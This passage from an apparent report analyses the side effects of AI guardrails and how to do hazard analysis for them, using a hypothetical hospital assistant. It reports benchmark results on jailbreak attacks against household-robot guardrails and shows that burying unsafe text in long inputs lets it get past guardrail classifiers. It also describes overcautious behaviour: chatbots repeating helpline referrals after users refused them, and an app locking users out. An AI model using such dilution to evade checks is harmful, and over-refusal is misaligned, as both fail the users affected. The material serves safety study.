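An intervention can also fail someone who really is in crisis. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that an abrupt refusal can feel like rejection and leave a distressed person isolated. In interviews for *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), one user worried that calling 988 could bring the police to the door, and a clinician feared that just giving a number could feel as if "the AI is hanging up on them". One person in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025) became frustrated when a chatbot kept recommending a helpline, and went to sleep without calling it. The study treats going to sleep as a sign that the immediate danger had eased, so it is unclear whether the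 chatbot's response did harm. These accounts describe how interventions can feel, but they don't measure how often interventions make matters worse.

How a product responds when a user refuses help therefore matters as much as detection. Nepal and colleagues had their simulated user turn down help up to ten times. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept recommending it through an average of 9.94 refusals, and Claude Opus 5.5 through an average of 0.01, meaning it nearly always stopped after the first. Of 8,818 replies that urged outside help, only 2% asked what was stopping the user from seeking it. The researchers tested the models without the safety layers that consumer apps may add, so a real app could behave differently. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review, includes one mental-health app that goes beyond a referral and blocks further use when it detects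 a safety concern, so a user who has already refused the helpline loses access to the app as well.

The harm a false alarm causes in crisis detection depends on what the flag triggers. *aipsy-judge* (2026) argues for sensitive detection by comparing a crisis flag to a smoke alarm, since a false alarm means a person takes a second look, while a miss can be far worse. This holds when the flag goes to someone who reads the conversation, but a false alarm does much more harm if the flag automatically locks the user out. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports that a filter that sorts crises into categories made 82 false-positive errors and 43 false-negative errors in a test on 898 messages. A company could accept those figures for a filter that alerts staff but reject them for one that ends conversations.

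### Doing harm by acting

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then set off again to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres, reaching about 12 km/h, before it stopped with her still underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

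As a safety measure, Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after some collisions, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash, and to stay put after others. According to Cruise's recall notice, the software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise, found that one of the car's cameras had captured the woman's legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified or tracked them. The car stopped only because another check registered abnormal wheel motion.

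This failure would not have counted toward either a miss rate or a false alarm rate. The collision was real and required a response, but the software selected the wrong fallback. Selecting the right one required identifying what the car had hit and where that person was after the collision, which takes the same sort of perception as driving.

Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and changed the software so that they would stay put after a similar crash. Always staying put would create other dangers, since a stationary car can block an ambulance. A developer can instead specify what must be true before each fallback begins. Before pulling over, the car would need positive evidence that nobody was underneath or directly in front of it. Without that evidence, it would wait for a person to check.

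Protective software outside AI can cause the same kind of harm. Boeing added a program called MCAS to the 737 MAX airliner because the aircraft's new engines had changed how it handled when the nose was high. If a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, the sensor in use gave readings that were far too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to bring it back up. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

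Bloomfield and Rushby list these crashes among failures caused by interactions between components, sometimes after a fault in one of them. MCAS worked as specified. In its safety assessment, Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter an unwanted activation. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had not adequately considered the many other cockpit alarms that the same faulty sensor would set off.

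In Boeing's redesign, MCAS compares both sensors and does not act if they disagree. It also acts only once each time the nose rises too high, and always weakly enough for the pilots to overcome it.

Comparing sensors makes false activations rarer, but it also disables the protection when the sensors disagree. Suppose each sensor fails on one flight in 100,000, and the failures are independent. Software that uses one sensor then receives a false reading on one flight in 100,000. Software that needs two sensors to agree receives two false readings on at most one flight in 10 billion, but it is out of action on about one flight in 50,000. Comparing sensors is worthwhile if flying without the protection is much less dangerous than a false activation.

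The hospital would face a similar choice if its classifier also suspended a patient's medicine reminders whenever it flagged a possible overdose. A false alarm could then lead someone with epilepsy to miss a tablet, so the hospital should want stronger evidence before suspending reminders than before sending a question to the nurse.

Automatic emergency braking can cause a crash if a car brakes hard for no reason and the driver behind hits it. In 2022 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints of unexpected braking with nothing in the way. Six of the complaints alleged a collision with minor injuries. The complaints don't show how often this happens, because many drivers never report an event and NHTSA had not verified the reports it received. In 2021 Tesla recalled 11,704 cars because a communication fault that appeared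 after a software update could cause false collision warnings or sudden emergency braking.

Avoiding false activations can also be dangerous. Uber's developers had programmed the car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona to delay hard braking by one second, so that it would not react to false alarms.

NHTSA issued a rule in 2024 that requires automatic emergency braking in new cars, with a deadline of September 2029 for most manufacturers. The rule includes two tests for false activation, in which the car drives at 80 km/h either over a steel plate like those that road crews lay across trenches or between two parked cars. In both tests, the automatic system may not add more than 0.25 g of braking, a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity, to whatever the driver applies.

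NHTSA has described these tests as a baseline that cannot rule out other false activations. They do not cover bridges, shadows or sharp bends. Even on steel plates, a car that braked falsely once in 1,000 passes would complete 100 test runs without doing so about 90% of the time.

The rule also requires cars to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 100 km/h. The carmakers' trade association challenged the rule in court in January 2025. It argued that cars built to meet this requirement would brake earlier than other drivers expect, which could cause rear-end collisions. Its members would have to pay for the technology, so they have a financial interest in opposing the rule. But there is a real tension, because a system that must brake earlier has to act on less evidence that a collision is coming.

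### Slowing or obstructing the product

Some guardrails cause problems by intervening too often or taking too long. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, measured this for embodied agents, AI systems that control a body such as a robot's. They gave simulated household robots 300 safe tasks and 300 unsafe instructions, and disguised the unsafe ones with five attack methods. They added six guardrails to the same agent, one at a time. Some guardrails checked the instruction, and sometimes a camera image, before the agent made a plan (the perception stage). Others checked the finished plan, or each action just before the agent carried it out (the control stage).

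The table gives results for an agent that used the language model GPT-4o. The two classifiers, Llama Guard and EMBGuard, worked from text alone.

| Guardrail | Safe tasks blocked | Safe tasks completed | Attacks that led to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 64.8% | 47.7% |
| AgentSpec (control) | 3.4% | 63.8% | 35.6% |
| Llama Guard (planning) | 21.7% | 53.0% | 21.2% |
| EMBGuard (planning) | 31.1% | 45.8% | 19.6% |
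| RoboSafe (control) | 91.0% | 11.3% | 5.8% |

RoboSafe prevented the most harm but left the robot able to do little. It uses a language model to write and apply safety conditions for each action, and the conditions were far too sensitive in harmless situations.

The stage at which a guardrail acts can matter as much as its design. Llama Guard blocked 21.7% of safe tasks when it checked plans, but only 2.7% when it checked instructions. Wang and colleagues suggest that a plan's individual actions, such as picking up a knife to make a salad, look riskier out of context. Checking plans did not improve safety, since 21.2% of attacks still led to harm, compared with 20.1% when Llama Guard checked instructions. EMBGuard showed a smaller difference. In an agent using the language model DeepSeek-V3.2, it blocked 18.1% of safe tasks at the perception stage and 26.8% at the planning stage.

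Giving the classifiers a camera image reduced false alarms but increased misses. At the planning stage, Llama Guard blocked fewer safe tasks with the image (11.7%) but missed 66% of attacks, up from 44%. This may be because an image full of ordinary household objects makes a dangerous instruction look more innocent.

The delay varied widely between guardrails and models. RoboSafe made the agent take 4.45 times as long over the safe tasks with GPT-4o, and 20.4 times as long with DeepSeek-V3.2. Another guardrail, RoboGuard, made it take 15 times as long with DeepSeek-V3.2. Both guardrails use a language model for key steps of their checks. AgentSpec, which compares actions with fixed rules, added almost no delay, and the classifiers usually added little. The 20-fold slowdown is therefore an extreme result for one guardrail with one model.

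For chatbots, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, cite measurements of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for different guard models. They give the total response time of a product with filters on both sides of the language model as

$$L = T_{\text{input}} + T_{\text{model}} + T_{\text{output}} + 2T_{\text{net}}$$

The first and third terms are the times the filters take, the second is the time the model takes, and $T_{\text{net}}$ is the network delay for each filter. The terms are added because each step has to wait for the one before. The hospital's patients would hardly notice an extra 1.4 seconds, but a drone flying at 15 metres per second would cover 21 metres in that time.

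A guardrail at the control stage can also leave a task half done, because it intervenes after the agent has carried out part of its plan. If a robot has switched on the stove when the guardrail blocks its next step, simply stopping leaves the stove on. RoboSafe and RoboGuard can ask the agent for a safer plan instead of ending the task, which takes longer but may avoid this problem. With GPT-4o, RoboGuard failed to intervene in 82% of attacks, but only 24% of attacks led to harm. Wang and colleagues attribute this gap to RoboGuard's replanning.

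### Giving false confidence

A guardrail can increase the risk it is meant to reduce if people trust it and relax other precautions. For example, the hospital's pharmacists might stop checking samples of the assistant's answers once the classifier is running, or the assistant's developers might accept a less safe language model.

There is little direct evidence on whether people take fewer other precautions when an AI product has a guardrail. A convincing study would compare developers or users with and without a guardrail and record what other precautions they took. Older evidence comes from a trial in Munich in the 1980s, in which taxis with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as taxis without them, and observers noted that drivers with the new brakes drove less carefully. This result may not apply to AI guardrails, because taxi drivers can feel how well their brakes work, while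 most chatbot users never notice the filter.

In discussing people who approve an AI's actions, Amer and colleagues cite a survey in which knowledge workers who were more confident in generative AI reported putting less effort into critical thinking. They stress that this is an association in self-reports and does not prove a decline. They also warn that a person can approve every operation while no longer examining its purpose. Adding an approver helps only if that person has the information, time and authority to refuse.

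Parents may rely on a safeguard in a similar way. ChatGPT can alert a parent when it detects signs that a teenager may be in danger. Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested ChatGPT with 450 prompts and received only two alerts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). OpenAI disputed the findings. Some of the prompts may not have called for an alert, so the tests don't give a miss rate. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) adds that parents receive no notifications unless they link their account to the teenager's. Parents who watch their children less closely because they have alerts would be taking a risk, though the tests don't show whether any do.

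Adults can name a trusted person for ChatGPT to contact. Chatterjee (2026) reported in *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* that someone in a crisis may find this hard to set up. A company that counts such a feature among its safeguards needs to know how many at-risk users have switched it on.

Users can cope with a guardrail's weakness more easily if it is predictable. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that people learn when to rely on a system only if it behaves consistently. A user who has seen the crisis banner once may assume that it will appear whenever the danger is serious, but in the team's tests it was often absent in the more serious cases.

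Developers can overestimate a guardrail by testing it on short texts. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) tested 13 guardrail models, two of them in both a strict and a loose setting. They placed an unsafe text among neutral Wikipedia passages and increased the total length from 256 to 32,768 words. With those two models in their strict setting, the 13 models caught an average of 76% of the unsafe texts at the shortest length, 45% at 4,096 words and 25% at the longest. Their average accuracy on safe texts barely changed, so users would have had little reason to notice the decline.

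Length explained only part of the drop in detection. When Chen and colleagues padded the input with copies of the unsafe text instead of Wikipedia passages, detection fell only from 85% to 68%. The larger drop came from dilution, in which harmless material takes up most of the input and draws the guardrail's attention away from the dangerous part. Dilution might also explain why normal test results made the crisis banner disappear in ChatGPT Health, but nobody has tested that.

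At the longest length, GPT-OSS-SafeGuard still caught 69% of unsafe texts, while WildGuard caught 0.1%, down from 86%. About 40% of WildGuard's outputs at that length contained no usable verdict, and Chen and colleagues counted these as errors. A developer has to decide what the product does when the guardrail returns no usable verdict. If the product lets the input through, the guardrail can miss a danger without any warning, but if it blocks the input, long harmless messages will raise more false alarms.

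A patient could trigger this effect innocently by pasting in a long discharge letter and asking at the end whether to double tonight's dose. Attackers can also exploit weaknesses like this. One remedy is to split the text into chunks and check each separately. This improved the average result of six guardrails by 22% across five benchmarks when the settings varied with the length of the text. But it would not help with a danger spread over several chunks, such as three painkillers that a patient mentions far apart.

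LongGuard used padded documents, which don't develop the way real conversations do. Common Sense Media (2025) tested longer conversations about mental health and found that chatbots did well in brief exchanges but much worse as conversations went on, because safeguards weakened and the chatbots missed warning signs. Those tests covered whole products, so they can't show how much of the decline came from the filters and how much from the models. Both results are reasons not to approve a product based only on tests of single messages.

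### When the side effects are worth accepting

None of these harms is by itself a reason to remove a guardrail. Every guardrail that Wang and colleagues tested reduced the share of attacks that led to harm. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, found that cars with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking ran into the vehicle ahead about half as often as similar cars without them. That benefit would outweigh a few false activations, though a full comparison would also count how often the equipped cars get hit from behind.

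A less aggressive guardrail may keep most of the benefit. Suppose one in 100 instructions to a household robot is an attack, and the robot uses DeepSeek-V3.2. Based on the benchmark's figures, over 10,000 instructions Llama Guard at the perception stage would prevent about 24 harmful outcomes but also stop the robot from completing about 260 tasks. RoboSafe would prevent about 27 harmful outcomes but stop about 4,100 tasks. Preventing three more harmful outcomes could justify losing that many tasks if each outcome was a house fire and the tasks were making coffee, but not if the tasks were bringing people their medicine. With GPT-4o, RoboSafe would prevent about 14 more harmful outcomes than Llama Guard.

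For mental-health chatbots, the figures needed for such a comparison hardly exist. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* found only two studies that reported formal monitoring of adverse events, and none that defined the term. Without records of adverse events, a developer can count the crises a filter detected but can't tell whether users were better off.

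The hospital could run its classifier silently for a month, scoring questions but blocking none, to learn how many false alarms to expect. This would not show what happens to patients who have to wait. To learn that, the hospital would have to introduce the classifier in some departments before others and count every kind of harm, including missed doses and late treatment. The counts would be small, so even a large reduction could be hard to detect. If a year of 100,000 messages led to 20 harms without a guardrail and 7.6 with one, the difference would be barely distinguishable from chance.

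The hospital could find out sooner by following up false alarms. If 1% of messages are dangerous, and ignoring any harm from waiting, the limit for Llama Guard was one harmful false alarm in 370. If staff contacted 1,110 patients whose harmless questions had been blocked and found that none had come to harm, the hospital could be 95% confident that the true rate was below that limit. At 7,326 false alarms a year, it would take about eight weeks to collect that many. But even if the true rate were only one in 1,000, there would be a two-in-three chance of finding at least one harmed patient in the sample, and the hospital would then need a larger sample to decide.

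## How to analyse the AI component and the guardrail together

Hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a product can reach a hazardous state. It has to cover the guardrail as well as the AI component, because a guardrail can also fail or cause harm. Safety standards required such checks on protective measures long before today's AI products. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks, requires manufacturers to check that a measure against one risk does not introduce new risks or affect others (van Vroonhoven, 2022, *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971*). This rule is clause 7.5, "Risks arising from risk control measures", in the 2019 edition. According to Pharma Intelligence's *Crosswalk*, it was clause 6.6 in the 2007 edition. ISO 12100, a machinery standard, similarly requires designers to look for further hazards whenever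 they add a protective measure.

Newer documents deal with AI, but none fully covers a product like the invented hospital assistant. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, discusses AI inside a safety function, non-AI safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI used to design safety functions. The hospital's classifier is a safety function that uses AI, and its dose filter works without AI. ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Its Part 3, which gives examples, was still a committee draft when the comment period closed in April 2026.

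For medical devices, the final draft of ISO/TS 24971-2, which ISO (2025) put to a vote, explains how to apply ISO 14971 to machine learning. But BSI, the British standards body, states that the document does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI. IMDRF's *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from an international group of regulators, makes some recommendations for generative AI but is not meant to be comprehensive. The hospital would therefore have to rely largely on general methods of hazard analysis. Three are in common use, and each can reveal dangers that the others miss.

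### From failures to their effects

Engineers have used failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) since the 1940s, at first for military equipment. A team starts by listing the parts of a product and what each is supposed to do, then writes down how each could fail to do it. For every failure, the team records the likely causes, the effect on the product and on people, and how anyone would notice. It then decides which failures matter most, changes the design and goes through the list again.

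Nobody can list the components inside a language model that might fail, as they could list the valves and seals in a pump. The team can instead treat the model as a single part and list the kinds of wrong answer it might give. The team can also apply FMEA to the steps of training, such as collecting and labelling data, which is one of the methods ISO/IEC suggest.

For the invented hospital assistant, the analysis might begin like this:

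| Part | Failure | Possible cause | Effect | How staff could notice | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | States too high a dose | It confuses adult and child doses | A patient may take too much | Pharmacists read a sample of answers | Block doses above the maximum in the drug list |
| Language model | Gives a normal dose of the wrong medicine | Two medicines have similar names | A patient may follow instructions for another drug | Software compares answers with patients' records | Block answers about medicines not in the record |
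| Language model | Leaves out an interaction | It does not know what else the patient takes | A patient on a blood thinner may take ibuprofen | Staff test it with incomplete questions | Give it the medication record |
| Language model | Gives worse answers after an update | The supplier changed the model without notice | Earlier test results no longer apply | Staff rerun a fixed set of questions every week | Require notice and approval before updates |
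| Classifier | Scores a dangerous question as safe | The patient uses slang or another language | A wrong answer may reach the patient | A nurse reads a sample of low-scoring questions | Lower the threshold |
| Classifier | Scores a harmless question as dangerous | The question contains the word "overdose" | The patient waits and the nurse's queue grows | Staff follow up a sample of flagged questions | Raise the threshold |
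| Classifier | Returns no score | The service is down or the message is too long | Unchecked questions may go to the model | Software raises an alarm when scores are missing | Send unscored questions to the nurse |
| Routing rule | Flags a question but does not deliver it | The message queue has failed | The patient waits for a reply that never comes | Software sends a test message every few minutes | Resend until the nurse's app confirms receipt |

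The IMDRF lists changes to a supplier's general-purpose model among the risks of AI in medical devices. It also lists alert fatigue, which could make a working classifier useless if the nurse starts to skim the questions it flags.

The table lists both lowering and raising the threshold as remedies. Each makes sense in its own row, but the hospital can't do both, so someone has to compare remedies across rows. Sending unscored questions to the nurse has a similar problem. At 10,000 questions a month, the nurse normally receives 678, or about one an hour. If the classifier stops working, she receives all of them, about 14 an hour, and the urgent ones wait behind the rest. It may be safer to close the assistant during an outage and show patients a telephone number.

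Many teams rank failures by scoring each from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiplying the scores. Very different failures can get the same result. A wrong-medicine answer that scores 9 for severity, 2 for frequency and 7 for detection gets 126, as does a false alarm that scores 3, 7 and 6. The hospital might reasonably fix the wrong-medicine answer first because it could kill someone. But van Vroonhoven warns against looking only at the worst cases, since a milder harm that happens much more often can be the larger risk.

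FMEA usually considers one failure at a time, so it can miss a harmful combination of small ones. Medical Device HQ's *The illustrated guide to risk management for medical devices and ISO 14971* adds that FMEA covers only faults, whereas ISO 14971 also covers normal use. Suppose the classifier correctly flags a question at three in the morning and the question reaches the nurses' queue, but no nurse is on duty. The FMEA table has no row for this because every part worked.

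### From a harm back to its causes

Fault tree analysis works backward from one harmful event, called the top event, to its possible causes. A team joins the causes with AND if all of them are necessary, or with OR if any one is enough. It then breaks down each cause in the same way until it reaches events whose likelihood it can estimate or that it has no reason to divide further.

A small tree for the hospital could have this top event: a patient who asked a dangerous question comes to harm by following the model's answer. All of the following must happen (AND):

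- The question reaches the language model, for either of two reasons (OR):
  - the classifier misses it;
  - the classifier returns no score and the product lets the question through.
- The model writes a dangerous answer.
- The patient follows the answer and comes to harm before anyone corrects it.

Engineers look for minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of events that are enough to cause the top event. This tree has two, one for a miss and one for a missing score, and each contains three events. If the hospital later added a telephone line that bypassed the classifier, the tree would gain another branch and cut set. A cut set with only one event would mean a single failure could cause the harm.

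The tree can also give an estimate. Suppose the classifier is out of service 1% of the time and otherwise misses 6% of dangerous questions. The chance that a dangerous question reaches the model is

$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.06 = 6.9\%$$

Suppose also that the model answers 10% of dangerous questions dangerously, and that 20% of those answers lead to harm. With 2,400 dangerous questions a year, the hospital can expect

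$$2{,}400 \times 0.069 \times 0.10 \times 0.20 \approx 3.3$$

harms a year, compared with 48 without the classifier. Preventing unscored questions from reaching the model would lower the figure to 2.9. Halving the miss rate would lower it to 1.9, so the hospital should probably work on misses first.

This estimate assumes that the events are independent. If the classifier missed half of the questions that the model gets wrong, the total would be about 24 harms a year.

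A fault tree also covers only the harm that the team put at the top. The tree above leaves out patients who wait too long for an answer. That harm needs its own tree, in which a patient urgently needs advice, the classifier sends her question to the nurse, and no useful reply arrives in time. The reply could fail to arrive because nobody is on duty, the queue is too long or the message is lost. Sending unscored questions to the nurse removes a branch from the tree for dangerous answers, but it also makes a long queue more likely. A hospital that drew only the tree for dangerous answers would record the improvement and miss the added risk of delay.

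### When no part has failed

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) looks for dangers in how the parts of a product control one another. Leveson writes in *STPA Handbook* that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components even if none of them has failed. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, applies to AI another of Leveson's lessons, that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Reliable parts can still interact unsafely, and a product with an unreliable part can be safe if its other parts prevent accidents.

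*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) sets out four steps. In the first, the team lists the losses it wants to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the hospital, the main loss is injury to a patient. One hazard is a dangerous instruction on a patient's screen, and another is a patient's urgent question going unanswered. Including the second hazard brings harms caused by the guardrail into the analysis from the start.

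The team also decides what the analysis covers, which should be everything the designers can influence. The hospital's analysis should therefore include the nurses' rota, even though it isn't part of the software.

Next, the team draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. A controller can be a person, an organisation or a program. It gives instructions, called control actions, to whatever it controls and receives feedback from it. The hospital's managers set the classifier's threshold and the nurses' rota. The classifier determines whether the model or the nurse answers, and the answer influences what the patient does.

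The diagram can reveal missing feedback. In the original design, the classifier receives no information about whether a nurse is on duty, and the managers receive none about how long patients wait.

Each controller acts on a process model, which is a representation of what it controls. Dobbe cites Leveson's observation that accidents often happen when the process model does not match reality. The hospital's routing rule has an unwritten process model in which someone is ready to read every question it sends.

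The team then examines each control action and asks when it would be dangerous to leave it out, to take it, to take it at the wrong time, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. For the action "send to nurse", the answers might be:

| When is it dangerous... | Example | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| ...not to send the question? | A patient has taken her blood thinner twice, and the model wrongly tells her to take the evening tablet | Flag every question about a dose taken by mistake |
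| ...to send it? | No nurse is on duty, and the patient waits for a reply | Confirm that someone can answer before promising a reply |
| ...to send it too early, too late or out of order? | The nurse sees the question only after the evening tablet was due | Show the nurse when the next dose is due, and put urgent questions first |
| ...to stop too soon or continue too long? | The patient's next message goes back to the model, which answers before the nurse does | Leave the conversation with the nurse until she closes it |

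The question about stopping too soon applies only to actions that last for some time, such as handing over a conversation, and not to sending a single message. If the hospital treats each message separately, the patient may get conflicting answers from the nurse and the model. If the nurse keeps the conversation for too long, a harmless question a week later will still wait in her queue.

In the last step, the team works out loss scenarios, which explain how each dangerous case could arise. Suppose a quarter of the flagged questions arrive at night, when no nurse is on duty. That is about 170 a month, including 47 dangerous ones. The classifier sends these questions because it has no information about the rota. The patients wait because they have read in the app that a nurse will reply. The managers leave the rota unchanged because they see only how many questions arrive, not when. Retraining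 the classifier would not fix any of these problems.

The hospital could require the assistant to check whether a nurse is available. If none is, the assistant could page an on-call pharmacist. If the pharmacist doesn't respond within ten minutes, the app could tell the patient that nobody can answer before morning, give an out-of-hours number, and explain when to call an ambulance.

This remedy adds a control action, so the team has to ask the same questions about paging the pharmacist. At the current false alarm rate, about six questions a night would wake the pharmacist, and four of them would be harmless. After a few weeks, the pharmacist might turn down the alert volume. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), which applies STPA to products with machine learning, likewise has the team repeat the analysis whenever the control structure changes.

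STPA gives no probabilities, so the hospital can't use it to work out whether the night-time gap or a missed question causes more harm. It also takes a lot of expert time. A team could use STPA to find hazards, draw fault trees for the most serious ones, and apply FMEA to the parts that appear in those trees. Teams that combine the methods should first agree on what their terms mean, because "hazard" means any potential source of harm in ISO 14971 but a dangerous state of the system in STPA.

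### STPA applied to real AI projects

In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) studied how well STPA suits AI and used what they learned to write a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). They examined a model that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, a learning program that sets insulin doses, and image generators that artists use for storyboards.

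Rismani carried out the analyses, and participants mainly supplied information. For the sepsis model, Rismani spoke to its developers and used a published paper. Two researchers met Rismani regularly over several months to discuss the insulin program. For the image generators, eight people gave interviews and 15 took part in a workshop. These participants included developers and artists. Students on a graduate course later tried the guideline, and their feedback led to changes.

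All four steps of STPA worked for AI, but some needed adapting. The list of losses had to include things such as loss of privacy and creativity as well as injury. It was also harder to determine who controlled whom. Doctors are in control if they may ignore the sepsis warning, which is then only feedback, but if the hospital requires them to follow it, the model in effect controls them and the diagram changes.

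The same could happen in the invented hospital. Suppose the app shows the nurse a draft answer from the language model for each flagged question. Officially, the nurse decides what to send. But if she has 30 seconds for each question and her manager asks why she rewrites so many drafts, the model largely determines what she sends, even though the guardrail passed her the question to guard against the model.

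The image generator analysis is the most relevant to guardrails, because it covered a product with one filter on users' prompts and another on the finished images. Rismani and colleagues found 16 unsafe control actions, many of which concerned the people who set up the filters. For example, the team responsible for safety might deliver its requirements too late, so that the product launches with old filters. Staff might reuse a threshold that suited another product because they lack the time or knowledge to change it. The product team might receive no feedback from the image filter, and so never learn that it works badly. Analysts using FMEA could list a badly set threshold as a failure, but might not ask who chose it or how they would discover the mistake.

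The study also found a kind of loss scenario that STPA does not usually consider, because conventional equipment has fixed capabilities. Retraining or wider use can change what an AI component does faster than anyone updates its safeguards.

These scenarios describe what could go wrong, and the researchers did not check them against later accidents. The study therefore shows that a trained analyst can use STPA on AI products, but not how many of the real hazards STPA finds. The researchers also compared STPA with FMEA for image generators and concluded that STPA was more structured and better at finding hazards that come from a product's context, such as how a company organises its work. They developed PHASE themselves, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

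The results also depend on the analyst. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that analysts who are free to choose which people and organisations to include in the diagram can also leave some out. Describing every relationship as control and feedback also loses some detail, for example when a nurse and a pharmacist reach a decision together. Analysing one stage of the image generator took Rismani 10 to 12 hours.

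### Choosing a remedy

ISO 14971 ranks the remedies a team can choose from once it knows what can go wrong. As van Vroonhoven explains, the preferred option is an inherently safe design, in which the dangerous situation can't occur. If that is impossible, the manufacturer adds protective measures, such as a cover or an alarm. Warnings, instructions and training come last.

Workplace safety uses a finer ranking with five levels:

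| Level | In a workshop | In the invented hospital assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Elimination | Stop using a dangerous machine | Answer no questions about doses |
| 2. Substitution | Use a less toxic solvent | Show sentences that pharmacists have approved |
| 3. Engineering controls | Put a cover over a blade | Add the classifier and the dose filter |
| 4. Administrative controls | Change how staff work | Have a nurse approve answers |
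| 5. Protective equipment | Give staff goggles | Give patients a card to check doses against |

Most AI guardrails belong to level 3 or 4, but they may be weaker than those levels suggest. The classifier has to detect a danger before it can act, unlike the cover on a blade, so it is weaker than most engineering controls. A nurse's approval may add little protection if she is tired and the answers are usually right. The ranking is a reason to consider changing the product before adding a guardrail, but it can't show how well a particular guardrail works.

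The hospital needs to know how often the model gives dangerous answers on its own, because the guardrail will let some of them through. For ordinary medical devices, Van Vroonhoven discourages manufacturers from estimating the risk without a protective measure that is always part of the design. This is sensible for a cover that users can't remove, since nobody will use the device without it, but the advice needs care when applied to AI guardrails.

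ISO 14971 separates two probabilities that help with this choice:

$$P = P_1 \times P_2$$

Here $P_1$ is the probability that a hazardous situation occurs, and $P_2$ is the probability that it then leads to harm. The classifier lowers $P_1$, because fewer dangerous answers reach patients. A clear instruction to check with a pharmacist lowers $P_2$, because fewer patients act on the dangerous answers that still get through. If each measure halves its probability, the risk falls by three quarters, as long as patients don't stop checking because they trust the classifier.

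### When the analysis can stop

Each safeguard can create a need for another. The classifier depends on a nurse, the nurse on an on-call pharmacist, and the pharmacist on a pager that works at night. If the team has to analyse every addition, the work may seem endless.

ISO 14971 deals with this by requiring manufacturers to decide in advance how much risk they will accept. After each round of measures, the manufacturer estimates the remaining risk and compares it with that limit. If the risk is too high, the manufacturer looks for further measures. If no further reduction is practicable, it may examine whether the device's benefits outweigh the risk. If they don't, it must change the device, restrict its use or abandon it. Setting the limit first makes it harder for a team that has spent two years on a product to accept whatever risk remains.

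A simple model shows why adding safeguards may not be enough. Let $R_{k-1}$ be the expected number of harms a year before a team adds safeguard number $k$. The safeguard removes a share $s$ of those harms and causes $a$ new ones, so that

$$R_k = (1-s)R_{k-1} + a$$

The safeguard is worth adding only if the harm it causes, $a$, is smaller than the harm it removes, $sR_{k-1}$. Suppose a product would cause 20 harms a year, and each safeguard removes 80% of the remaining harm but causes 0.5 harms a year itself. The total falls to 4.5 with one safeguard, 1.4 with two and 0.78 with three. If the limit is one harm a year, the team can stop at three.

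Each further safeguard of this kind reduces the total by less than the one before, and the total never falls below $a/s$, which is 0.625. If the total must not exceed 0.5, no number of these safeguards will be enough. The team would have to find a safeguard with fewer side effects or change the product, for instance by excluding patients who take blood thinners. In practice, the lowest achievable total is usually higher than $a/s$, because later safeguards often miss the same cases as earlier ones and so remove a smaller share.

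The team also has to consider all the remaining risks together, since several small ones can add up to a large one. Van Vroonhoven mentions that relying on a single measure to control two separate risks may be a cause for concern. In the hospital, the same nurse might receive questions from the classifier, answers blocked by the dose filter, and everything that arrives during an outage. Each arrangement could look acceptable on its own and still fail on a night when she has to handle all three.

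A limit on risk doesn't help with hazards that nobody has thought of. Rismani and colleagues suggest that several analysts, preferably with different backgrounds, compare their lists. The ISO guidance in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (2023) includes engineers, clinicians and people who service the equipment among its examples of useful team members. For example, a nurse who works nights would probably have noticed the gap in the rota before any engineer did.

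Comparing lists can also give a rough idea of how much is missing, with a method that ecologists use to count animals. If two teams work separately and find $n_1$ and $n_2$ hazards, with $m$ in common, the estimated total is

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If one team finds 20 hazards, the other finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 25. The teams have found 23 between them, so about two may be missing. The true total is probably higher, because both teams tend to find the obvious hazards and overlook the obscure ones. If the lists had only five hazards in common, the estimate would be 60, and it would clearly be too early to stop looking.

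A chain of fallbacks can end at a service that exists independently of the product. The hospital can give patients the ambulance service's number without analysing how that service works, but it has to check that the number appears when everything else has failed, and in a language the patient can read.

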